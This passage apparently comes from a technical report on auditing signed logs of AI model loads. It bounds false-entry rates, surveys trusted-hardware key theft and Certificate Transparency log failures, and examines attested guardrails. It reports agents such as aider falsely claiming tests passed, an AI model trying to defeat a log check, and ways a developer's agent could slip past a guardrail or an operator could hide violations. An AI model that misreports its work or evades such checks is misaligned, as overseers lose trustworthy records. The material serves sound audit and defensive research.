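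### Five causes and a bound

Such an entry can arise in five ways:

- **Forged signature:** someone produces a valid signature without the key, because the signature scheme or the software that checks it is broken.
- **Stolen key:** someone takes the signing key and signs whatever they like.
- **False report:** the rightful signer uses its own key to sign something untrue.
- **Wrong subject:** the signed measurement is accurate, but it describes something other than what ran.
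- **Replay:** someone presents an old attestation as a new one.

For each cause, take the probability that an entry picked at random verifies and is false for that reason. Then:

commission rate ≤ forged signature + stolen key + false report + wrong subject + replay

This is called the union bound. The sum may be higher than the true rate because it counts an entry with two causes twice, but it can't be lower as long as the list of causes is complete, even if the causes aren't independent. An auditor who thinks of a sixth cause should therefore add a sixth term.

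The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Cause | Probability per entry | Expected false entries in 9,960 |
|---|---|---|
| Forged signature | 2^−128, or 3 × 10^−39 | 3 × 10^−35 |
| Stolen key | 0.01% | 1 |
| False report | 0.15% | 15 |
| Wrong subject | 0.05% | 5 |
| Replay | 0.02% | 2 |
| Sum | 0.23% | 23 |

The commission rate is between one and five times its largest term. An auditor who knew only that false reports were the most common cause, at 0.15%, could place the total between 0.15% and 0.75%.

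One random guess has roughly a 2^−128 chance of defeating a signature scheme of the usual strength. Someone who made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten billion of succeeding. An operator can quote this forgery probability accurately and still tell readers almost nothing about the commission rate, because the other four terms in the sum don't depend on it. Lowering the forgery probability to 2^−256 would leave the sum at 0.23%, whereas halving the number of false reports would lower it to about 0.16%.

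2^−128 is too optimistic even as an estimate of the chance of forgery, because it assumes that the scheme has no flaw and that everyone has implemented it correctly. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip, so an attacker could load malicious microcode. Even a one-in-a-million chance that an entry is false because of such a flaw is more than 10^32 times larger than 2^−128.

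### Keys taken from attestation hardware

Two attacks in autumn 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server could cheaply steal a key held inside a trusted execution environment. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes the earlier attack, WireTap, to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the later attack, also called TEE.fail, which works on newer machines.

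| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Intel products affected | SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors |
| Other products affected | None reported | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 processors; Nvidia Confidential Computing |
| Physical access | Required | Required |
| Stated cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
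| Time needed | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The Intel processor generations come from Intel's 2025 security notice, *TEE.fail*. The times come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this kind of hardware. Chuang and colleagues, who built their equipment from second-hand parts, say earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

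According to the forum post, the WireTap researchers forged SGX attestations that Intel's verification library accepted. They used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. In TEE.fail, the researchers signed a TDX attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and it verified at Intel's highest trust level. They had stolen the signing key from a fully updated machine, so requiring the latest security updates would not have protected a verifier.

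Chuang and colleagues also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads without any hardware protection.

On AMD's processors, the researchers extracted a signing key that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. The theft of such a key is still serious for a log. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, for example, anyone who stole the protected environment's signing key could sign false scores.

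Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to prevent these attacks. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan to provide mitigations. Nvidia learned of the findings in 2025 and acknowledged them, according to CyberInsider. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption on current processors with a microcode update, so the weakness will probably remain for the life of the machines.

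The need for physical access, which SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* also reports, is a substantial obstacle for an outsider attacking a guarded data centre, but hardly one for an operator that owns its servers. Chuang and colleagues point out that the manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use the hardware precisely to avoid trusting the operator. An auditor of an AI company that runs its own data centre has the same problem, because the company under audit has physical access to the servers.

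How often anyone forges attestations is unknown. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only weak evidence that such forgery is rare, because a successful forgery is designed to look like an ordinary attestation and might leave little trace.

Some attacks cost even less or need no physical access. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* describes BadRAM, in which researchers faked AMD attestations using equipment that cost less than $10. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an attack called Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations without touching the hardware. The researchers report a 100% success rate. An auditor could not rely on guards and locked doors to prevent this attack.

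### Showing who holds the machine

An attestation normally identifies the software and the type of processor but not the building the processor is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its protected virtual machines and run it on their own Intel server. The resulting attestation looks just like one from Google's data centre, because it includes no signed statement from Google about where the server is. Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations do identify their clouds, but the verifier has to trust the cloud company as well as the code.

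Chuang and colleagues say some users of this hardware have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a server is in a secure cloud, or by accepting only particular processors they know are in secure places. Intel has published a mechanism for operators to sign a statement that they control a given processor, but the tools for using it were not yet available when the forum post appeared.

The value of such a statement in an audit depends on who signs it. If the cluster's operator rents its servers from an unrelated cloud company, that company's signature is evidence that the operator could not easily tamper with them. If the operator owns the servers, its signature shows only that it had the physical access needed for an attack.

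### False reports from the rightful signer

In most logs, false reports probably cause more false entries than stolen keys do, because a bug or a dishonest instruction can produce them without a break-in. For this reason, even the highest assurance level in Abak's format covers only a record's origin, integrity and freshness, not its truth.

His format also distinguishes between a decision, the instruction that carries it out, the execution of an action, and the effect. An entry showing that a safety system ordered an agent to stop is evidence of the order, but not evidence that the agent stopped. If the agent kept running, an entry reporting that it had stopped would be false, but the entry recording the order would still be true, and counting it as a commission would be a mistake.

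Careful reading does not reliably catch a false record. Dai and colleagues gave AI readers the 14 records in which aider falsely claimed that all the tests had passed. When asked only what had happened in each run, Claude quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report in all 14. When asked whether the record was faithful, Claude flagged all 14. DeepSeek flagged 11, but it also flagged 11 of the faithful records.

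False data that enters before anyone writes the record is even harder to detect. When Dai and colleagues changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, the log of model messages misled an AI reader as well. The exit codes indicated a change in all 11 affected runs and in none of the 14 controls. The researchers had run the altering code 14 times, but three runs had no failed result to change.

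These counts are small and come from one agent program. The exact one-sided 95% confidence limits are 76% (lower) for the detection rate and 19% (upper) for the false-alarm rate. An exit code also gives little information about a process, such as whether a test passed. If the code had changed a measurement from 40 to 90 in the output of a command that succeeded either way, the exit code would have been the same, so the log would not have exposed the change.

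On the cluster, the equivalent of a false input would be software that sends the approved weights file to the hashing program and a different file to the processor that runs the model. The hashing program works correctly, and the signer signs exactly what it receives. An auditor could classify the resulting entry as a false report or as a measurement of the wrong subject. The choice doesn't affect the bound as long as she counts the entry in at least one term.

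### What an attested safety filter proves

With safety filters, an accurate measurement can leave out what a reader most wants to know. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a developer who advertises a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's inputs or outputs, but does not run it.

In their system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, along with a wrapper program that controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware measures the guardrail and the wrapper. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover. For each request, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's input and the agent's response. The user can check the measurement against the public code and the hash against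 the conversation.

Jin and colleagues tested three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and verification failed every time. This is good evidence that they implemented the checks correctly. A confidence bound calculated from the number of trials would be misleading, though, because each check compares hashes or signatures the same way every time, so repeating it adds little evidence.

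A valid attestation therefore shows that the declared guardrail code ran before the response came out, but not that the response was safe. One of the guardrails in the experiment was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It missed 46% of the unsafe examples, each of which could pass with a valid attestation, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe.

All 46 of those attestations are errors of commission if the operator words the entry to claim that the response was safe, but all are true if the operator claims only that the guardrail ran. The hardware, key and signature are the same in both cases. An auditor should therefore establish what the operator is claiming in an entry before counting false entries, and should be suspicious of claims that go beyond what the hardware measured.

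A malicious developer could widen the gap by studying the public guardrail and designing an agent whose harmful answers get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs, and its attestations would still be true.

The signed entries would be false if the agent could bypass the guardrail. The private agent runs inside the protected area, so a flaw in the wrapper might let it execute its own commands there and send a response that the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing the developer to supply only text prompts, not executable code.

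In this experiment, the guardrail model ran on an outside service, as did the agent's main model, so the hardware measured only the code that sent them requests. Jin and colleagues say the code can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the verifier has to decide whether to trust that service. If the service replaced Llama Guard with a weaker model, the measurement would not change.

The system's delay is a minor drawback for a chatbot. Running inside the protected area made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and each attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but still only about 19 cents an hour.

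### Replay and reuse

The usual defences against replay leave some gaps. If the cluster uses an epoch identifier that changes every hour, an attestation made at 14:05 still looks current at 14:50. The operator could load the approved model once and present the same attestation for another load later in that hour. To prevent this, the verifier can require the signed data to include a unique identifier for each load and reject any attestation she has already accepted.

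Dai and colleagues had an AI model try to defeat their comparison. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence and in none of the 65 that used newly written text. Against the stricter rule, which rejects repeats, it failed in all 50 attempts. That rule also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one program, which is a fairly high rate of false alarms if somebody has to investigate every flag.

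### Tracing entries to their source

The auditor estimates the rate of false entries by drawing entries at random and checking each one against independent evidence. Before looking for that evidence, she should write down what would exist if the entry were true, such as a matching download record held by the storage company.

Abak's test for whether a witness is independent is a useful guide to whether evidence is independent. The witness must have a different identity and key from the producer, and the verifier must have accepted the witness as independent. A different key alone is not enough, because one organisation can hold many keys.

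An auditor who uses an AI model to trace entries should not let the model judge where its evidence came from. Dai and colleagues had three models answer questions about agents' runs and quote the passages supporting their answers. A mechanical rule then identified who wrote each passage. The figures below are shares of each model's quotations, and "corroborated" means a quotation rests on something other than the agent's own words.

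| Model | Corroborated, according to the rule | Corroborated, according to the model | Quotation not found in the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | 87% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41% | 96% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 94% | 15% |

Even the rule's figures are generous for an audit, because they include tool output that the agent program itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the program. Software can check authorship and exact quotation with little computation, and a person can then decide whether the evidence supports the entry.

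The auditor's evidence may not reveal every cause of false entries. If she traces 300 entries and finds a matching download for each, her 95% upper bound of 0.97% covers entries for loads that never happened, whether the cause was a stolen key, a false report or a replay. But she would miss a false entry from a server that downloaded the approved weights and then loaded a different model from its own disk, because the download record would match the entry.

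She could look for such cases by rerunning some of the server's answers on the approved model. Applying both checks to the same 300 entries is more efficient than using a separate sample for each. If the checks make no mistakes and all 300 entries pass both, the bound for the two kinds of error together is still 0.97%. With separate samples of 300, she would have to add two bounds. To keep 95% confidence in the total, she could calculate each at 97.5%. Each bound would then be 1.2%, for a total of 2.4%.

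### When one key signs many entries

Unlike most other causes of false entries, a stolen key also casts doubt on true entries. If a thief and the operator's software sign with the same key, nobody can use the signatures to tell their entries apart. Every entry signed with that key becomes suspect, even if the thief added only one.

In Abak's format, once a verifier has revoked a key, no record signed with it can have a higher status than internal consistency, including records from before the key was stolen. A date inside the record does not prove that it was signed before the theft, because the thief could have written any date. The verifier would need independent proof of when the record was signed.

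A witnessed checkpoint can provide that proof. Suppose the auditor learns that someone stole the cluster's only signing key, no earlier than the 12th day of a 30-day month. If loads were evenly spread, about 3,650 entries were already in the checkpoint at the end of day 11, and the theft gives her no new reason to doubt them. She can no longer rely on the signatures of the other 6,310 or so, 63% of the log. If she can't establish when the key was taken, she can't rely on any of the 9,960 signatures. She probably won't be able to establish this if the operator extracted the key from its own hardware, since no outsider would have seen it happen.

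Separate keys for each server limit the damage only if the verifier knows which key belongs to which server. Chuang and colleagues could use one stolen Intel key to sign forged attestations on any processor. If an attacker steals one key, a verifier who accepts any genuine Intel key would therefore accept forged entries for all 20 servers in the cluster. If the verifier keeps a list that ties each server to its own processor, the same theft affects about 500 entries.

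Suspect entries may be true, and the auditor can estimate how many are false by tracing a random sample of them to a second record. Tracing does not depend on the operator's signature, so the sample gives a valid bound as long as the second record is sound and does not rely on the stolen key. False entries made with a stolen key tend to arrive together, so the auditor cannot use a clean month before the theft to predict the month after it.

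## Records and signatures that fail verification

In the illustrative month, ten of the cluster's 9,960 entries describe real loads but fail verification. An auditor can find these entries in seconds but needs much longer to work out why they fail. The failed check alone does not show whether a machine broke or somebody tampered with the record.

There seem to be no published corruption rates for logs of AI systems in everyday use. The best field evidence comes from public Certificate Transparency logs, whose operators and users discuss failures openly.

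### How a genuine record can fail

The simplest cause of failed verification is a flipped bit. A hardware fault, or a cosmic ray striking a chip, turns a single 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The hash then no longer matches the data, but the mismatch does not show whether the data or the hash changed.

A database can also return the wrong data for an entry whose stored hash is correct, for example after someone moves the data to a new server.

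Verification can fail when the signer and the verifier serialise data differently, meaning they write it out as different bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues list Unicode among the pitfalls of JSON, a common text format. The letter é can be one character or an e followed by an accent, and the two look the same on a screen but have different hashes. On the cluster, this kind of mismatch might affect every entry for a server with an accent in its name and no others. *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* describes two similar mistakes with website certificates that made genuine signatures invalid. Some software failed to copy one field of a log's signed reply, and some copied the field without decoding it first.

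A signature can fail verification because the signer used the wrong key or made an error in the calculation. Calculation errors can also expose the private key. Ristić (2023), in *Sabre CT Log Issued Invalid SCTs*, mentions research in which memory faults caused a computer to produce invalid signatures that revealed parts of its key. An auditor who finds an invalid signature should therefore ask whether the key is still secret before requesting a new signature.

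Finally, a verifier may reject a record because its key has expired or the operator has revoked it. Suppose the cluster's key expires on the last day of the month and the auditor checks the log a week later. All 9,960 entries fail if her software checks whether the key is valid today, but none fails for this reason if it checks whether the key was valid at the time of signing. She should report such failures separately from corruption, because the data, hashes and signatures still match.

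Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a signed record of a person's decision about whether a halted AI agent may resume. If the signing key has been revoked, the verifier accepts records signed before the revocation, with a warning, and rejects those signed later. To prevent replay, it also rejects records older than a set limit (300 seconds in the tests). Every genuine record would therefore fail the same check a month later, unless the auditor set the clock back to the time of the decision.

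### Failures of public certificate logs

Before issuing a website's certificate, a certificate authority submits the details to several public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt that commits it to publishing them. The authority puts the receipts into the certificate. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack enough valid receipts from approved logs.

Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors the logs, counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025. Sixteen were fatal to the log. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, sorts them as follows:

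| Type of failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Receipt issued but certificate never published | 6 |
| Certificate published too late | 5 |
| Outage of several days | 5 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 4 |
| Data loss | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 |
| Stolen private key | 1 |

Most of these are not corruption. A certificate that the log never publishes is an omission, and an outage may leave every entry intact.

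Ayer blames cosmic rays for only two of the 23 failures. Six resulted from a design that issues receipts before adding the certificates to the tree, and four more probably did. Another six came from unsuitable storage, usually a database. He recommends withholding the receipt until the operator has signed and stored a new checkpoint, keeping the data in simple files, and writing software that tolerates configuration mistakes. He estimates that these steps would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

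### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a verification failure in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor calculated a root hash from the log's first 65,569,149 entries. The result differed from the root in DigiCert's signed checkpoint. Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was not in the tree. After DigiCert reported that a bit had changed, he calculated the correct hash and tried flipping each of its bits in turn. Flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that was in the tree.

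In the tree of four entries used earlier, c is the hash of entry 3, d is the hash of entry 4, h combines c and d, and k is the root. If a bit flips in c before the software calculates h, then h and k are both wrong, and the software signs the wrong k.

Entries 1, 2 and 4 still pass their inclusion proofs, because the operator builds the proofs from the same stored hashes. Entry 3 fails, because the verifier hashes it and gets the correct hash, c, which isn't in the tree. Anyone who downloads all four entries and rebuilds the tree will get a root that doesn't match the signed one. The same will happen with every later checkpoint, even if all the new entries are sound.

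In the Yeti 2022 log, one of about 65.6 million entries was known to be corrupt, but nobody could use the published entries to reproduce any checkpoint that covered it. Entries and checkpoints in the same log can therefore have very different corruption rates.

A hash chain has a similar problem if the software stops at the first broken link. Suppose entry 2,000 of the cluster's 9,960 is damaged. Software that continues past the break reports one bad entry (0.01%), while software that treats that entry and all later ones as unverified reports 7,961 (80%). An auditor should find out which kind she is using before reporting a rate.

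### Why DigiCert could not repair it

DigiCert could not have replaced entry 65,562,066 with data that matched the flipped hash without breaking the hash function, SHA-256. The only known general approach is to guess, which would take about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 4 × 10^57 years at a trillion guesses a second. The resulting data would almost certainly not be a readable certificate. The log's security depends on this difficulty, because an operator who could find matching data at will could also replace a true entry with a false one.

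The other option was to correct the hash and sign a new root. But DigiCert had already published a checkpoint for that length, and monitors treat two different roots for the same length as evidence that someone has altered the log.

Chrome retired Yeti 2022, so certificates with its receipts also needed a receipt from another log in good standing. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) says the flipped bit would have kept interfering with monitoring. He found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

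An auditor with only one log to check could be more flexible than a browser. If the operator disclosed the flipped hash, she could rebuild the tree with that hash in place of the correct one. If the resulting root matched the checkpoint, she would know that every other entry was unchanged since the operator committed to it. She would still have to decide what to do about the damaged entry, but she wouldn't need to discard millions of sound ones.

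### From one entry to a whole batch

Nessie 2024, another DigiCert log, failed in May 2023 because a bit flipped in the data of entry 65,051,339. The bit was in a website's public key and evidently flipped before the software calculated the hash, so the hash matched the wrong data. The fault was visible only because the log also held the certificate authority's original submission, which had the correct key. DigiCert could not correct the entry without changing the root, so Chrome retired this log too.

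A verifier who checked only the hashes would have accepted that entry. Under the definitions used here, the entry is a corruption if verification compares it with the original submission, and a commission if it doesn't. A flipped bit can create a false entry with valid hashes even when no one is dishonest.

The damage to Oak 2022, a log run by the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, was more extensive but easier to repair. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, describes the sequence:

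1. In December 2021, Let's Encrypt moved the log to new databases, and the transfer missed some rows.
2. While the rows were missing, someone resubmitted certificates that were already in the log. The software did not recognise them and stored them again with new timestamps.
3. The old entries now pointed to the new rows, so the log returned the right certificates with the wrong times.
4. When Let's Encrypt restored the missing rows, it skipped these ones because rows for them already existed.

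Most or all of the resubmissions came from Let's Encrypt's own monitoring tool, which submits old certificates to test the log. The tool was supposed to get back the original receipt each time, but it did not raise an alarm when it got a new one.

Nobody reported the problem until March 2022, more than three months later. Gable believes that most monitors read only new entries. They would notice if an entry they had already read were erased from the log's history, but not if the log began returning wrong data for it. A dishonest operator could exploit this by waiting until the monitors had read an entry before returning wrong data for it.

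To find the damage, Let's Encrypt scanned about 160.5 million entries for timestamps out of order. The scan took just under eight hours and flagged 3,483 entries. Comparing these with Google's mirror, a full copy of the log, showed that 370 were damaged. The mirror had the correct data for all 370, and Let's Encrypt used it to repair the log within days. The repair worked because the restored data matched the hashes in the tree, which were still correct. At the same speed, scanning the cluster's whole log would take about two seconds, so an auditor has no reason to check only recent entries.

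Sabre, a log run by the company Sectigo, produced a much larger batch of failures. In March 2023, Sectigo moved it to new software and configured it with the private key of a test log called Dodo. For about 20 hours, Sabre signed everything with the wrong key, so its signatures were valid for Dodo but not for Sabre.

SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) examined the roughly 164,000 submissions from those hours. Certificate authorities should have checked the receipts and rejected the bad ones. Of the 35 authorities that used Sabre during the incident, 12 had put bad receipts into certificates, six had not, and there was too little evidence to tell for the other 17. Those 12 had made 153,694 of the submissions, about 94%. Sectigo could correct the key, but website owners with affected certificates generally had to replace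 them.

Yeti 2025 had a smaller problem of this kind in May 2025, when it returned two invalid signatures within half a minute. The certificate authority GoDaddy's software had checked the format of the log's replies but not the signatures, according to the company's incident report, *GoDaddy* (sdeitte, 2025). The company added the signature check in June.

DigiCert already had doubts about its Yeti 2025 log, which held 1.25 billion entries, because it had tested the software only up to a billion (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert working to address log issues*). A similar log, Nessie 2025, had just failed at about 880 million entries, when an overloaded database left entries out of the tree. Chrome retired Yeti 2025 in July. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) cites "unrecoverable errors" but doesn't give their cause or the number of damaged entries, so readers can't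 calculate a corruption rate from it.

| Log | What went wrong | Known extent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeti 2022 | Flipped bit in a stored hash | One entry, and every checkpoint that covers it | Impossible |
| Nessie 2024 | Flipped bit in an entry's data | One entry | Impossible |
| Oak 2022 | Database returned wrong timestamps | 370 entries | Restored from Google's mirror |
| Sabre | Wrong signing key | About 164,000 receipts | Key corrected, but many certificates needed replacing |
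| Yeti 2025, May | Invalid signatures | Two receipts | Both certificates revoked |
| Yeti 2025, July | Not stated | Not stated | Log retired |

Some damage does not make verification fail. In August 2025, Cloudflare found that its new Raio logs had stored some certificates without the complete chain of certificates linking them to a trusted authority. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, calls this recoverable because the tree does not cover the chain field, and says Cloudflare planned to rewrite the stored data. Leaving a field out of the tree makes repairs easier, but it also lets the operator change that field without anyone detecting the change from the hashes. A log of model loads should therefore include the hash of the weights in the tree.

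### Accident or tampering

The pattern of damage sometimes helps identify the cause. In Yeti 2022, the two hashes differed in a single bit. Swapping one certificate for another would have changed about 128 of the 256 bits, so the damage did not come from a swap. Someone with access to the server could still have flipped the bit on purpose to make the log unusable.

Innocent mistakes can also look like fraud. A monitor would expect to see inconsistent checkpoints if an operator were showing different logs to different people. But Ayer traces three of the four cases to a key reused for a test log, a botched database recovery, and a test log connected to the live system's data.

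In May 2020, attackers broke into another DigiCert log, Log Server 2, through flaws in the software that managed its configuration, and may have stolen the signing key. O'Brien (2020) writes in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome "cannot distinguish accidental misbehavior from intentional misbehavior" and therefore treats nearly every incident as intentional.

Chrome's response was still fairly mild. It retired the log but kept counting the log's existing receipts toward the total that each certificate needs, even though about a day passed between the break-in and the cut-off date. O'Brien explains that rejecting the log entirely would have invalidated millions of certificates, and that the requirement for a second receipt from a log in good standing protected users. DigiCert (2020) said its other three logs were unaffected because they ran on completely different infrastructure.

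A stolen key produces false entries that pass verification rather than corrupted entries, but Chrome's response is also relevant to damaged logs. A browser could tolerate a damaged log because it has a second receipt to check. An AI operator that keeps one log and signs it with one key has no second receipt, so its auditor may have to reject the damaged log.

An outside copy helps most in establishing the cause. If the auditor had copies of the cluster's ten corrupt entries from before the damage, she could see what they used to contain. Ordinary loads of the approved model would suggest an accident, but ten loads of an unapproved model would be hard to attribute to one. Without a copy, she should report the ten entries as unexplained, even if the operator plausibly blames a faulty disk.

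### A failure rate from Yeti 2022

It is tempting to turn the Yeti 2022 failure into a rate of one in 66 million. Suppose that each entry independently had a probability p of a fatal bit flip, and that observation stopped at the first one, at entry n. The probability that no flip occurs in n entries is close to e^(−pn). The limits of a 95% interval are the rates at which a failure this early, or this late, would have a probability of 2.5%:

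1 − e^(−pn) = 0.025, which gives a lower limit of about 0.025/n

e^(−pn) = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n

With n = 65,562,066, the interval runs from about one in 2.6 billion to one in 18 million. The standard exact interval for one error in a sample of fixed size has the same lower limit but a higher upper limit, about 5.6/n, because such a sample could have ended long after its last error, whereas this one ended at the error.

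This calculation doesn't give a rate for logs in general, since Yeti 2022 was chosen because it failed. Suppose there are 100 logs with 100 million entries each, and the true rate is one flip in 10 billion entries. On average, one flip will occur across all the logs, and it is equally likely to occur at any entry. If it occurs halfway through a log and someone studies only that log, the estimate will be one in 50 million, which is 200 times too high. The 95% interval will also exclude the true rate, because its lower limit will be one in two billion. The interval would include the true rate only if the flip occurred after entry 250 million, and none of the logs is that long.

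Including even one log that did not fail lowers the estimated rate a great deal. According to a DigiCert employee in the discussion that Blevins started, Yeti 2024 had almost 1.5 billion entries. It does not seem to have had a fatal bit flip, since the two failures that Ayer blames on cosmic rays are presumably those of Yeti 2022 and Nessie 2024. Combining Yeti 2022 and Yeti 2024 gives one flip in about 1.6 billion entries. A proper estimate would need the number of entries in every log, including those that never had a problem, and a count of the flips that operators repaired before anyone else noticed.

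The other incidents don't give reliable rates either. Oak 2022's 370 damaged entries were 2.3 per million, but they all came from one faulty migration, and the number depended on how many old certificates somebody resubmitted while the rows were missing. All of Sabre's receipts were bad for 20 hours, though almost all would have been fine on an ordinary day. An AI operator's corruption rate is likely to vary in the same way, so an auditor should ask about migrations and key changes as well as counting failed entries.

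### Tests that tamper with agent logs

For AI agents, most published evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter records and check whether software detects the changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues made each kind of change at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. Eight positions were spread through the log, and the others were its last two events. The final row of the table refers to a second, conflicting version of the log.

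| Change | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event edited | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Event deleted | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Events reordered | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Conflicting version | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. The 90% detection rate depends on the ten positions the researchers chose to edit, so the position that failed matters more to an auditor than the rate. If the researchers had edited all 10,000 events in turn, the chain would have caught 9,999 of the edits, but it catches none if an attacker edits only the last event.

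The Merkle trees fixed this by committing to events in batches of 100. A log of 10,000 events fills exactly 100 batches, so a finished tree covered even the last event. In a log still in use, up to 99 recent events might be in an unfinished batch, and the test did not measure how well the system protects them.

Fernandez reports a larger test, in which he applied nine attacks to each of 200 signed records and the verifier detected all 1,800. If these trials were independent, the upper bound on the share of attacks that succeed would be 0.17%. But repeating the same check on 200 records adds little evidence, as with the repeated tests of the attested safety filter.

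Counting each kind of attack once gives nine successes in nine, and an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. Even this bound is optimistic, because Fernandez did not pick the nine at random from all possible attacks. Six of them change signed data and keep the old signature, so they test much the same thing. The nine did not include a record signed with a revoked key or a copy resubmitted within the 300-second limit, although the verifier has rules for both.

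An auditor should therefore ask how many different cases a test covered, not how many trials it ran. For the cluster's log, useful cases would include the first and last entries, an unfinished batch, an unusual character in a server's name, a change of signing key and a restart after a crash.

Tests should also check whether genuine records pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues had no false alarms, and Fernandez's 200 unaltered records all verified, but in each experiment the same project wrote both the signing and the checking software. A serialisation fault could easily go unnoticed because both programs would make the same mistake. A better test would have someone else write a verifier from the published specification and run it on real entries, including some from before the last software update.

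## Errors that are linked or deliberate

The bounds calculated so far assume that the auditor draws single records at random from one log. These bounds are too low if she draws records in groups that tend to fail together. They can also be accurate but irrelevant if the audited party chooses which events to hide.

### Records from the same machine

Suppose an operator has several thousand machines, each with its own records. Getting access to a machine is the slow part of the audit, so the auditor picks 30 machines at random and checks 10 random records on each. She finds no errors. Putting 300 checks into the zero-error formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate.

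This bound is too low if errors cluster by machine. A failing disk may damage half the records on one machine and none on the next, so each further record from the same machine adds less information than a record from somewhere else. The correlation ρ measures how alike a machine's records are. It is 0 if two records from one machine are no more alike than two from different machines, and 1 if each machine's records are either all right or all wrong. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated error rate:

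design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of records checked per machine. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect, and it gives the number of independent records that would be equally informative. The table shows results for 10 records from each of 30 machines.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% bound with no errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
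| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

The bounds in the middle rows are approximate because the design effect describes the variance, not the exact chance of drawing a sample with no errors. If half the records on every faulty machine were wrong and all other records were right, ρ would be about 0.5 and an exact calculation would give a bound of 4.8%.

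Checking more records on the same machines hardly helps. With ρ = 0.5, checking 100 records on each of the 30 machines would take ten times as many checks and lower the bound only from 5.3% to 4.9%. Checking three records on each of 100 machines would lower it to 2.0% with the same 300 checks as before. Checking one record on each of 300 machines would restore the original 0.99%.

The auditor can estimate ρ from an earlier audit that found errors, but not from a clean sample, which has no errors to compare. Without such an audit, the cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count machines instead of records.

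Reports from AI training suggest that faults cluster in this way. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two language models, describes a faulty machine that had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs. *SCOUT* (2026), which describes a system for locating faulty hardware during training, notes that a defective AI chip may fail only on particular inputs. An auditor should therefore check different kinds of work as well as different machines. Neither source gives a value of ρ for a log.

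Errors on different machines can also be linked. If all 30 machines run the same logging software, one bug can affect them all, and a clean result is weak evidence of how the next version will behave. As noted earlier, two incomplete records can also miss the same events, and a stolen key casts doubt on everything it signed.

### How often violations go unlogged

The cluster's omission rate of 0.60% is an average over all loads. A verifier who wants to know whether the operator ran an unapproved model needs the omission rate among violations instead. An operator who wants to hide violations has a reason to make that rate much higher than the average.

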